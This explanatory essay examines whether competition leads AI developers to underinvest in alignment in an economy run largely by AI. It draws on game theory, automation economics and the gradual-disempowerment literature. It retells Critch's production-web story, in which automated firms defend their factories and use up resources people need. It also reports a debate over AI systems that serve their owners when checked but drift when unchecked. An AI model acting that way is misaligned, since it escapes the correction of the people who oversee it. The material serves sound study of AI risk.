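# Competitive pressure and investment in AI alignment in an economy run largely by AI

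## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete on speed, price and capability. Since about 2013, researchers in AI safety and AI governance have argued that this competition will reduce how much the companies spend on making their systems do what people intend. The strongest form of the argument concerns an economy in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions. In such an economy, the researchers claim, a company that takes the time to make its systems safe will lose business to companies that do not, and people will be unable to find the resulting faults.

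Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems come to do most economic work and to make most economic decisions.
2. Making these systems aligned, and checking that they are, costs time or money.
3. A company that bears this cost loses ground to rivals that do not bear it.
4. People cannot catch the faults that follow when companies skip the work.

Therefore companies invest less in alignment than everyone, the companies themselves included, would prefer.

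The argument draws on work by several writers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled mathematically how competition to build the first powerful AI can lead teams to skimp on safety precautions. The blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, imagined automated banks, investors and manufacturers trading with one another until the economy had drifted out of human control, though he did not expect the future to look like that. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described automated systems that grow too complex for human reasoning to correct, in a world where any state that slows down falls behind. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, attributed the danger to competitive pressure itself, which in his stories pushes people out of the economy whichever company or system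 takes each step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the reasoning from the economy to culture and the state, and argued that people could lose influence over all three without any sudden takeover. Only the 2013 paper contains a formal model; the other four works rely on scenarios, so their strength depends on how plausible each step is.

### Four terms

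Alignment here means the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves intend. Kulveit and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the degree to which any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want. An AI system can be aligned in the narrower sense and still cause harm, as when a trading program does exactly what its fund intends and ruins people who never dealt with the fund.

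Alignment investment is the money, computing power and staff that a developer uses to align its systems and check that they are aligned, plus the delay this work causes. Delay counts because a company that holds back a finished model for a month of tests gives up a month of sales and a month of its lead, even if the tests are cheap. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed the broader category of responsible development, which also covers effects on society and security against misuse. The costs they list include data collection, testing, research into social impact, limits on performance (such as a speed cap on a self-driving car) and products that a company decides not to build. Their reasoning also applies to alignment investment, because it depends only on the work using time and money that a company could have spent on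 getting ahead.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car. A carmaker has a commercial reason to protect its customers, but a much weaker reason to protect pedestrians unless a court or regulator provides one. A company in this position will spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders even if it has no competitors.

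An equilibrium, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Every party may dislike the outcome and still have no reason to be the first to change its choice.

Externalities and bad equilibria explain different shortfalls in safety spending. An externality leads a company to spend less than the public would want, while a bad equilibrium leads companies to spend less than they would choose if they could choose together. The argument's conclusion is about what everyone would prefer, so it depends on both. Companies in a price war, for example, are also in an equilibrium they dislike, but their customers gain from it, and antitrust law exists partly to keep companies from escaping it. A contest in cutting safety work is worse because much of the harm falls on people outside the contest.

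### If a premise fails

Companies could underinvest in alignment even without an AI-run economy, and Askell and two colleagues derive the shortfall for ordinary companies run by people. All three wrote from OpenAI, a leading AI developer, and the company repeated the warning under its own name in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). An AI-run economy increases the scale of the problem, because more of what people depend on runs through systems with uncorrected faults and fewer people are in a position to step in. If AI systems remain one tool among many, the shortfall looks more like the ones governments already know from cars and chemicals.

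If alignment instead costs nothing, or pays for itself because customers prefer systems that follow instructions, competition gives companies no reason to cut back on it. Even a purely selfish company will then align its systems.

Safety work might also be a real burden without putting any company at a competitive disadvantage. Being first is not always an advantage, because a company that enters a market late can copy the front-runner's research, learn what customers want and wait for the regulations to settle. Askell and colleagues accept this and present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which moving first brings at least a moderate gain. A rule that imposed the same safety burden on every competitor would also make the premise false, since no company would fall behind the others by complying.

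If people can catch the faults that skipped work causes, the company that skipped it bears the cost, because buyers leave, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market forces already make the manufacturer bear much of the cost of failure. They doubt that these forces are strong enough for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, its developer may not know how risky it is, and the harm may be too diffuse to trace to one company or too large for any company to pay for. People also have to catch the fault in time, and for a catastrophe that cannot be undone, that means before it happens.

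Competition may itself weaken human review, because review slows a business down and a company under pressure will want to cut it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to companies that hand control to AI systems. They add that AI labour will probably run too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee anyway. If they are right, people's inability to catch faults comes partly from competition and partly from the technology itself.

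The argument also depends on an unlisted condition, that nobody changes the rules. Companies that would all prefer more alignment investment have a reason to agree on it or to ask a government to require it. Whether an agreement would hold depends on what each company would gain by breaking it, as two small games show.

### Two games

Two companies, A and B, each choose to be careful (to pay for alignment work) or hasty (to skip it). The payoffs stand for everything a company cares about, from profit and market share to its fear of a disaster. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

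| Prisoner's dilemma | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A scores 3 by being careful and 4 by being hasty. If B is hasty, A scores 1 by being careful and 2 by being hasty. A therefore scores one point more by being hasty, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both are hasty and score 2 each, although they would score 3 each if both were careful. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game, now called the prisoner's dilemma, at the research organisation RAND in 1950. Its name comes from a story about two suspects under separate interrogation, each of whom does better by betraying the other.

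Now change the payoffs so that a company would rather share a careful market than win a hasty lead.

| Stag hunt | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A hasty** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 for care and 3 for haste, so A prefers care. If B is hasty, A gets 2 for haste and 1 for care, so A still prefers haste. The game has two equilibria in which each company makes a definite choice. In one, both are careful, and in the other, both are hasty. The game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

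The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, separates two motives for this defection. Greed is what a company gains by being hasty rather than careful when its rival is careful, and fear is the same gain when its rival is hasty. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 4 − 3 = 1 and fear is 2 − 1 = 1. In the stag hunt, fear is still 1 but greed is 3 − 4 = −1, so a company cuts corners only because it expects its rival to.

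Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, care is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 to A, and haste is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 2. Haste is worth one point more at every value of *p*, so A will be hasty even if it trusts B completely. A mutual promise to be careful doesn't solve this, because each company still gains by breaking it. If a regulator penalises any hasty company by more than one point, care becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and both companies end up with 3 points instead of 2. Both would therefore have reason to vote for that regulator, provided it can tell who has been hasty.

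In the stag hunt, care is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 and haste is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2, so care is worth more when *p* exceeds one half. A is hasty at *p* = 0.4 and careful at *p* = 0.6, though only its opinion of B has changed. Openness about one's own safety work, or an inspection whose results the rival believes, may therefore be enough to bring about care without any fine. This is harder with more rivals if a single hasty one is enough to spoil the careful outcome. Five rivals, each careful with an independent probability of 80%, will all be careful only about a third of the time.

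Real companies face more than a single choice between two options. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can take more or less care, that they can underinvest without meaning to, and that they may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping its word. They also note that companies meet repeatedly and can respond to a rival's haste by rushing later themselves. This generally makes cooperation easier, so games played only once probably understate the chances of cooperation.

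### Which game developers are in

The size of the prize and the size of the shared danger determine which of the two games applies. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this for two countries racing to build AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The winner receives *A* and the loser receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both countries move at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that stays careful while the other hurries has a chance *x*, which is less than one half. If either country hurries, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

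A country that hurries alone therefore raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*. This increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to the country, and hurrying costs it *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the cost, and in a coordination game with the same structure as the stag hunt if the cost is larger. Suppose the winner receives 10, the loser receives 2, and a lone careful country wins 20% of the time. Hurrying alone is then worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so a shared cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 4 gives a stag hunt.

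A country that expects its rival to hurry does better by hurrying too, even if the shared harm is 4 or 400, because it suffers that harm either way. Greater danger therefore isn't enough to make countries cautious in this model. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries also need ways to verify each other's actions. The result depends on their assumption that one hurrying country is enough to cause the full harm. If two hurrying countries were more dangerous than one, a large enough danger would make care worthwhile no matter what the rival did.

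Their model also assumes that both sides see the danger the same way, but developers may well disagree about it. Suppose company A fears a disaster and has the stag-hunt payoffs, while company B thinks the danger is small and has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. B will be hasty whatever A does. A knows this and will be hasty too, because it would get 1 by being careful and 2 by being hasty. Both finish with 2, although mutual care would have given A 4 and B 3. Askell and colleagues describe the same mechanism in words, with the less cautious company's view of the risk leading the cautious one to expect no caution in return. Building trust will not help A, because its distrust of B is correct. Mutual care would require evidence that changes B's mind about the danger or a penalty that changes its payoffs.

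## Whether AI systems could become the main economic actors

The argument's first premise is that AI systems will come to do most economic work and make most economic decisions. People often say that AI would "dominate" such an economy, which may mean that AI systems would do most of the work, make most of the decisions, or own or control most of the resources. The evidence would be different for each of these.

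### Work, decisions and resources

Labour's share, the fraction of national income that workers receive as pay, is the usual measure of who does the work. Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed near 60% in the United States for more than a century. If it fell for years while output kept growing, the obvious explanation would be that machines were replacing workers, though economists would first have to rule out others, such as higher monopoly profits.

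Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines of all kinds did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, the share of income going to capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) rose only from 35% to 42%. The task counts are rough because Jones and Tonetti obtained them by querying ChatGPT's research tool. If they are even roughly right, machines can take over most tasks by number while workers still earn most of the income.

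Good evidence of whether AI systems make economic decisions would be the proportion of spending, lending and hiring that goes ahead without a person's approval, and how often human reviewers overrule the AI system. The overrule rate matters because a manager who approves 500 recommendations a day and has never refused one is not really making the decisions. Wage statistics are less useful, because national accounts record who receives money but not who chose to spend it.

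Ownership would show up in company registers, land titles and bank records, but control is harder to observe. An AI system controls a fund it does not own if, in practice, nobody else can redirect the money. The test would be whether the legal owners could stop a transfer or replace the system, and whether they would hear of a problem in time to do so.

AI systems can do work without making the decisions, and can make decisions without owning anything. Robots can build cars in a factory where human managers make every decision, and an automated trading fund can choose every trade while human investors own everything in it. An economy run largely by AI requires AI systems to work and decide, but not to own anything. Such an economy could still have high human wages, since people could earn good money from physical jobs in companies that AI systems manage.

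### How easily AI labour replaces human labour

Suppose an economy produces output *Y* from human labour *H* and AI labour *M*, with equal weight on each:

*Y* = (½*H*ʳ + ½*M*ʳ)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch between AI and human labour. If the relative price of AI labour falls by 1%, firms raise their ratio of AI to human labour by 2% when σ is 2, but by only 0.5% when σ is 0.5. Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

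In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, so human labour's share is *H*ʳ/(*H*ʳ + *M*ʳ), where *H* is human labour and *M* is AI labour. Suppose there is 100 times as much AI labour as human labour. At σ = 2, *r* is ½ and human labour's share is 1/(1 + 100^½) = 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. At σ = 0.5, *r* is −1 and its share is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

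The table shows how output and wages change as AI labour grows from 1 to 100 times the amount of human labour.

| Elasticity (σ) | Labour's share at the end | Output multiplies by | Total wages multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9% | 30 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 1% | 51 | 1 |

Workers can be well paid even if their share of the economy is small. At σ = 2, they receive 9% of an economy that is 30 times larger, so their total wages are 5.5 times what they were. At σ = 0.5, they receive almost everything, but the economy has only doubled, and more AI labour would not make it grow beyond that.

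In the bottom row of the table, human and AI labour are interchangeable, and wages stay at their starting level. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also assumes that the two are interchangeable in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can do. Machines then add to the supply of labour, and workers lose the extra value they had when labour was the scarce input.

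### Full automation or a remaining bottleneck

The calculation treats σ as a fixed number, but AI progress could change it. Economists who model automation usually divide work into tasks. A machine can replace a worker within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another, because extra roofing on a house doesn't make up for missing wiring. Whether human and AI labour behave as substitutes across the whole economy therefore depends on whether any essential task remains that only people can do.

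*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, and assumes that machines can perform more demanding tasks over time. If there is a maximum difficulty for human tasks, as the brain's finite computing capacity suggests, machines can eventually perform all of them and wages collapse. If there are always enough harder tasks that machines cannot yet perform, wages can rise forever.

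Wages can also collapse while some tasks still need people. In the basic version of their model, a machine and a worker are equally productive at any task both can do. If there is three times as much machine capacity as human labour, workers are scarcer than machines and earn more as long as over a quarter of tasks need people. Below a quarter, those tasks can no longer employ everyone, so some people must do tasks that machines can also do, and competition pulls everyone's pay down to what a machine earns. Building more machines makes human labour scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. In one simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, and they recover only after investment catches up.

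Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. His examples of bottleneck work include energy, logistics, science and decision-making. Hospitality, the arts and the work of judges may be supplementary. In the model, AI systems eventually take over all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

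Output in Restrepo's model then grows at the same rate as computing power. He counts each worker as the computing power that could replace them and adds this to the economy's actual computing power. Labour's share of income cannot exceed workers' portion of that total, and that portion shrinks towards zero as computing power grows.

This limit may be a long way off. Restrepo puts the economy's peak computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. They could not replace a workforce of billions unless software can do a worker's job with far less computation than a brain uses. Restrepo's result relies on computing capacity growing towards a possible long-run level of 10⁵⁴ operations per second.

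In *Discussion*, a published reply to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether computing power will keep growing that fast. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although progress has held up better in the parallel chips that AI systems use. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in both algorithms and hardware to run into limits. They also cite an estimate that, for many visual tasks machines can already do, employing people will remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

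One criticism of Restrepo is that he assumes more than he needs to, because AI could take over production without being able to do every job. It is hard to imagine a computer replacing an athlete, for example, since spectators value the human struggle, but an economy can grow without limit while sport stays human.

Jones and Tonetti also use a task model, but they concentrate on the tasks that AI has not automated. They call these weak links, because the scarcest task limits total output. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the automated tasks were cognitive work making up a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, rise by half at σ = 0.5, and more than triple at σ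 = 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. First, most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find elasticities below 1, commonly between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. Second, computers' share of income has fallen from 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if computers complement other inputs. These are sound reasons to think that past machines needed people, but they don't establish whether future AI systems will, because earlier computers were never close to being able to do every task.

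The two economists simulate several outcomes. If 3% of tasks always need people, machines become so abundant that capital's share of income falls to zero, and workers receive all the income while doing only 3% of the tasks. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share reaches 100% and growth explodes. If human tasks dwindle but never disappear, capital's share settles at about 36%. When the simulation follows the historical pace of automation, growth is almost identical in all three cases for the next 75 years, so the economy of 2026 provides little evidence about which outcome is coming. If the whole economy instead improved as fast as the computer industry has, full automation would produce explosive growth before 2060. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers may change.

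Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that large gains will not come until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) agrees with that timing, while accepting that AI capabilities will keep growing rapidly. Weak links do not delay harm in the same way. Jones points out that damage to a single link can be very costly, for example if someone attacks the financial system with an AI system that excels only at software.

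Physical work might limit automation for a long time. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking and seeing, are often hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines an economy in which some essential physical task can never be automated. Output is the product of cognitive work to the power 1 − β and physical work to the power β. Labour's share then settles at β, so at β = 0.3 workers keep 30% of income however much computing power there is. Restrepo assumes that computers will control machines capable of all the physical work. The paper changes that premise but leaves his reasoning intact, so the disagreement is mostly about what robots will be able to do.

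*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes another possible bottleneck, human checking of AI work. In reply to Restrepo, it argues that unchecked AI labour can produce things that look valuable while reducing the economy's real wealth, so people will still have to set goals, verify results and accept liability. But a company can skip a check and still sell the product, whereas a house without wiring is visibly unfinished, so checking will hold AI back only if customers, courts or regulators insist on it.

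### Comparative advantage

A common objection to forecasts of full automation is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than an AI system would, even if the AI system is better at everything.

Suppose an AI system can process 100 invoices or draw 20 sketches in an hour, while a person can process 2 invoices or draw 1 sketch. The AI system gives up five invoices for each sketch it draws. The person gives up only two, so the person should draw and the AI system should process invoices.

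Comparative advantage determines which job a person does, but the price of computing power limits how much that job pays. If running the AI system costs $1 an hour, it can draw a sketch for 5 cents, and no customer has reason to pay a person more. Drawing is still the person's best choice, because it brings in 5 cents an hour and invoices would bring in 2 cents. If computing power were so scarce that the AI system cost $1,000 an hour, the same person could earn $50 an hour from the same sketches.

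Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a defence of human work on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies partly on comparative advantage but accepts that it guarantees people work, not enough pay to live on. The defence also depends on people differing from AI systems in useful ways, on technology making workers more productive, and on human owners of AI systems spending some of their gains on services that people provide. These predictions about technology and taste could turn out to be wrong.

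Restrepo is more optimistic about wages than his title suggests. He reasons that workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so an efficient economy must pay workers as a group at least as much as they earned before AI, although individual workers can still lose.

Barnett's account shows how the guarantee could fail. Suppose labour earns 60% of income and capital earns 40% in a standard production function. If AI increases the supply of labour a hundredfold while the number of factories and roads stays the same, wages fall to about 16% of their old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages recover completely. But if 10 percentage points of capital's 40% go to land, which is in fixed supply, wages fall to about 63% of their old level when labour and other capital grow a hundredfold, unless better technology makes up the difference. A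 zone without AI would face the same problem, because it would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

Restrepo concedes that his proof depends on human skill and computing power being the only scarce inputs, but replies that AI would also help expand the supply of other inputs. Thompson and colleagues list rare earth minerals among the inputs that could still limit growth. They add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas work today is already partly automated, so his proof does not establish that today's workers would gain.

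Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. His forecast covers wages rather than living standards, since people might live on dividends or government payments. Even if wages stayed high, that would do little to weaken the argument's first premise, because everyone could have a well-paid job in an economy where AI systems did most of the work and made most of the decisions.

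### Where things stood in 2026

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A later correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

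Completing half of its tasks is a low standard for an AI system used in business. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI systems could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also describe the systems' abilities as jagged, because they fail at simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. Small failure rates compound when tasks depend on one another. If a job has ten steps and an AI system gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole job correctly only about 35% of the time, unless someone catches the errors.

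AI adoption is broad but shallow. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, discusses Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026*, an August survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on their operating profit had not risen from 37%. The adoption figures count companies that use AI at all or say they are expanding its use, so they don't measure how much of the work AI systems do.

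Weak-links economists would predict the flat profit figure, but profits would also look flat early in any transition. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* recommends scepticism about findings in either direction, because earlier technologies took years or decades to affect economic data and AI keeps changing while researchers study it.

Trials of AI-run businesses test decisions more directly. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small office shop for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging system, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. In a second phase later that year, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better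 record-keeping tools and added a second AI system as a manager. The business mostly stopped losing money, but people could still talk the models into bad deals. The customers were Anthropic's own staff, which made the test easier in some ways but also unusual, because they enjoyed trying to trick the models.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shopping agents tended to accept the first adequate offer, so responding quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Dishonest sellers could manipulate some models into sending them all their payments, while other models resisted.

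The models in both trials are well behind those of late 2026, so their specific mistakes may already be out of date. The trials still show that companies can hand over buying, pricing and negotiation before AI systems are good at them. Kulveit and colleagues expect costs to encourage this, because companies can copy an AI system for the price of the hardware, while human staff need years of training and are subject to payroll taxes and workplace rules.

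### Ownership and the law

AI systems cannot own property in their own name. The law gives that right to people and to organisations such as companies. Courts have refused to treat AI systems as people in related areas. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), for example, an American appeals court ruled that only a human can be an inventor under patent law.

Companies can act through AI systems. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every American state has adopted, allows automated programs to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A company that uses such a program owns what it buys through the program and must fulfill the contracts the program forms. It can also be liable for what the program tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed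 about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that some American company law might permit a business with no human members, run by software under its founding agreement. Other scholars dispute his reading. If he is right, an AI system could control property through such a company much as an owner would, although the company would hold the title.

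A company with human shareholders and directors can let AI systems choose its suppliers, set its prices and invest its money while humans still own every asset on paper. The directors keep the legal power to overrule the systems and a duty to supervise the business. How much control that gives them depends on whether they understand what the systems are doing and whether the company could still function if they switched the systems off.

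## Whether an AI-run economy would still serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy even if every AI system in it does what its owner wants. In this process, which they call gradual disempowerment, machines become more competitive than people in one role after another, in companies, governments and culture, and people lose influence as they become less useful. If they are right, solving alignment in this narrow sense would leave much of the danger in place.

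### How people lose influence

The economy serves people partly because companies need workers and sell much of their output to people who earn wages. Workers can quit, strike or refuse an order they think is wrong, and their spending steers production towards food, housing and holidays. A company staffed by AI systems has no workers who might refuse and pays no wages for anyone to spend.

Kulveit and colleagues identify four incentives that push companies towards AI labour and AI decisions: competitive pressure, the ease of copying AI systems, gaps in regulation, and falling investment in human skills. The regulatory gaps arise because lawmakers are slow to write rules for software to match the ones that cover human staff. Falling investment in skills can limit later choices. If medical students avoid radiology because they expect AI to read the scans, a hospital may have to buy an AI system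 ten years later even if its doctors would rather hire a colleague.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how replacing human managers with AI comes to seem inevitable because refusing brings an immediate economic disadvantage, although nobody sets out to surrender authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that human workers will face competition from teams of people and AI assistants before they face it from AI systems working alone. If these teams win business while their work reflects human values less and less, the economy could come to serve people less well while most of them still have jobs.

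Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking part of the economy, though they may be richer than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need. Suppose people's income falls from 60% of an economy of 100 units to 2% of an economy of 10,000. They now have 200 units instead of 60, but their spending directs only 2% of production. If AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, those 200 units buy only a third as much land and energy as the 60 did. Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute for anything in fixed supply.

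*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By this definition, people could be numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered. The paper adds that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to this outcome. People already depend on many things that they can still regulate and repair, such as the electricity grid, so rising AI adoption is only weak evidence that they will be permanently disempowered.

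### The production web

The best-known story of how competition could lead to an economy that no longer serves people is the "production web" in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with software that reads a company's cash flows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can also direct their staff, so they let it. Companies that don't automate their decisions this way fall behind.

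The most automated companies close deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with each other. They cover materials, construction, property and utilities, and include robotic factories that can build almost anything. Together they no longer need supplies from the rest of the economy. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software, and within a few years nearly all the human staff have left with generous severance pay. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are now too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail.

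Nobody has an obvious complaint at this point, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The main test under American antitrust law is whether consumers are worse off, and they aren't. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people agree that the companies must be stopped, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep people content, and their production gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people cannot survive.

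In other versions of Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed. In the version with automated banks, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose importance. All the versions end the same way, because competitive pressure rewards faster production regardless of who supplies it. If a government shut down one company, a rival would take over its role. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system care whether people survive.

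*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a point after which withdrawing AI would do too much damage. It compares AI infrastructure to power grids, which no country can switch off without immense harm. By that point, people would also have lost the skills they need to take back control.

Critch's story illustrates a mechanism, and it assumes that companies always make the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for decades, and customers, unions and licensing boards often resist automation. These frictions would slow the process but would stop it only if they lasted.

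### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano's own 2019 scenario also ends with people losing control, but he thought Critch's story left out a crucial step. In the discussion under Critch's post, he asked readers to imagine a company whose AI chief executive really does what the shareholders want. The company will automate everything, join the web of trades and produce as efficiently as its rivals, because that makes its shareholders richer, and then spend the gains as they wish. Competition may force companies to produce and reinvest, but it doesn't determine what the owners eventually do with the proceeds. At some point in Critch's story the shareholders stop benefiting, and Christiano asked which system makes the decision that causes this, and why.

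He asked the same thing about the later steps. An aligned chief executive would tell its board where the company was heading, explain the danger, and look for a way to avoid it, since the outcome would be a disaster for the people it served. If drinking water ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure water as to build factories.

An AI-run economy might stop serving people because owners who spend money on themselves would lose ground to owners who reinvest everything. Christiano agreed that they would lose ground, but thought it would happen far too slowly to matter. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. He estimated that this owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth simply grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the owner's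 wealth grows 6,900-fold and the share falls by only about 31%. By either estimate, the owner ends up thousands of times richer. Ordinary taxes move more money from people who save a lot to people who save little than this effect moves the other way.

Christiano concluded that people would be ruined only if something else went wrong. AI systems might be misaligned with their owners, or owners might fail to agree on how to avoid wars and other shared disasters. He thought misalignment was the main danger, and that aligning individual systems was the easiest way to reduce it.

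### Critch's reply

Critch accepted that his story involved a failure to agree, but not that the AI systems had to be badly misaligned from the start. In his account, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the directors correct it when it misjudges what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to carry on without them, even though it may warn the directors that it will serve them less well. Each company becomes a little less aligned as a result. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but stopping alone would put its own company at too great a disadvantage.

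He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A system that makes the right choice 99.99% of the time has practically no chance of getting a million independent choices in a row right. This matters if errors accumulate or if a single one could be fatal, but much less if people or other systems can correct each error as it arises.

To Christiano, a system that pleases its owners when they check and drifts from their wishes when they don't is a standard example of misalignment. The two men were partly arguing about what "misalignment" means, but they also disagreed about how much correction an AI system would need. If the system understands its board well enough to act on its behalf for a year, the board loses almost nothing by cancelling meetings. If it needs frequent correction, meetings slow it down, but cancelling them makes it less aligned.

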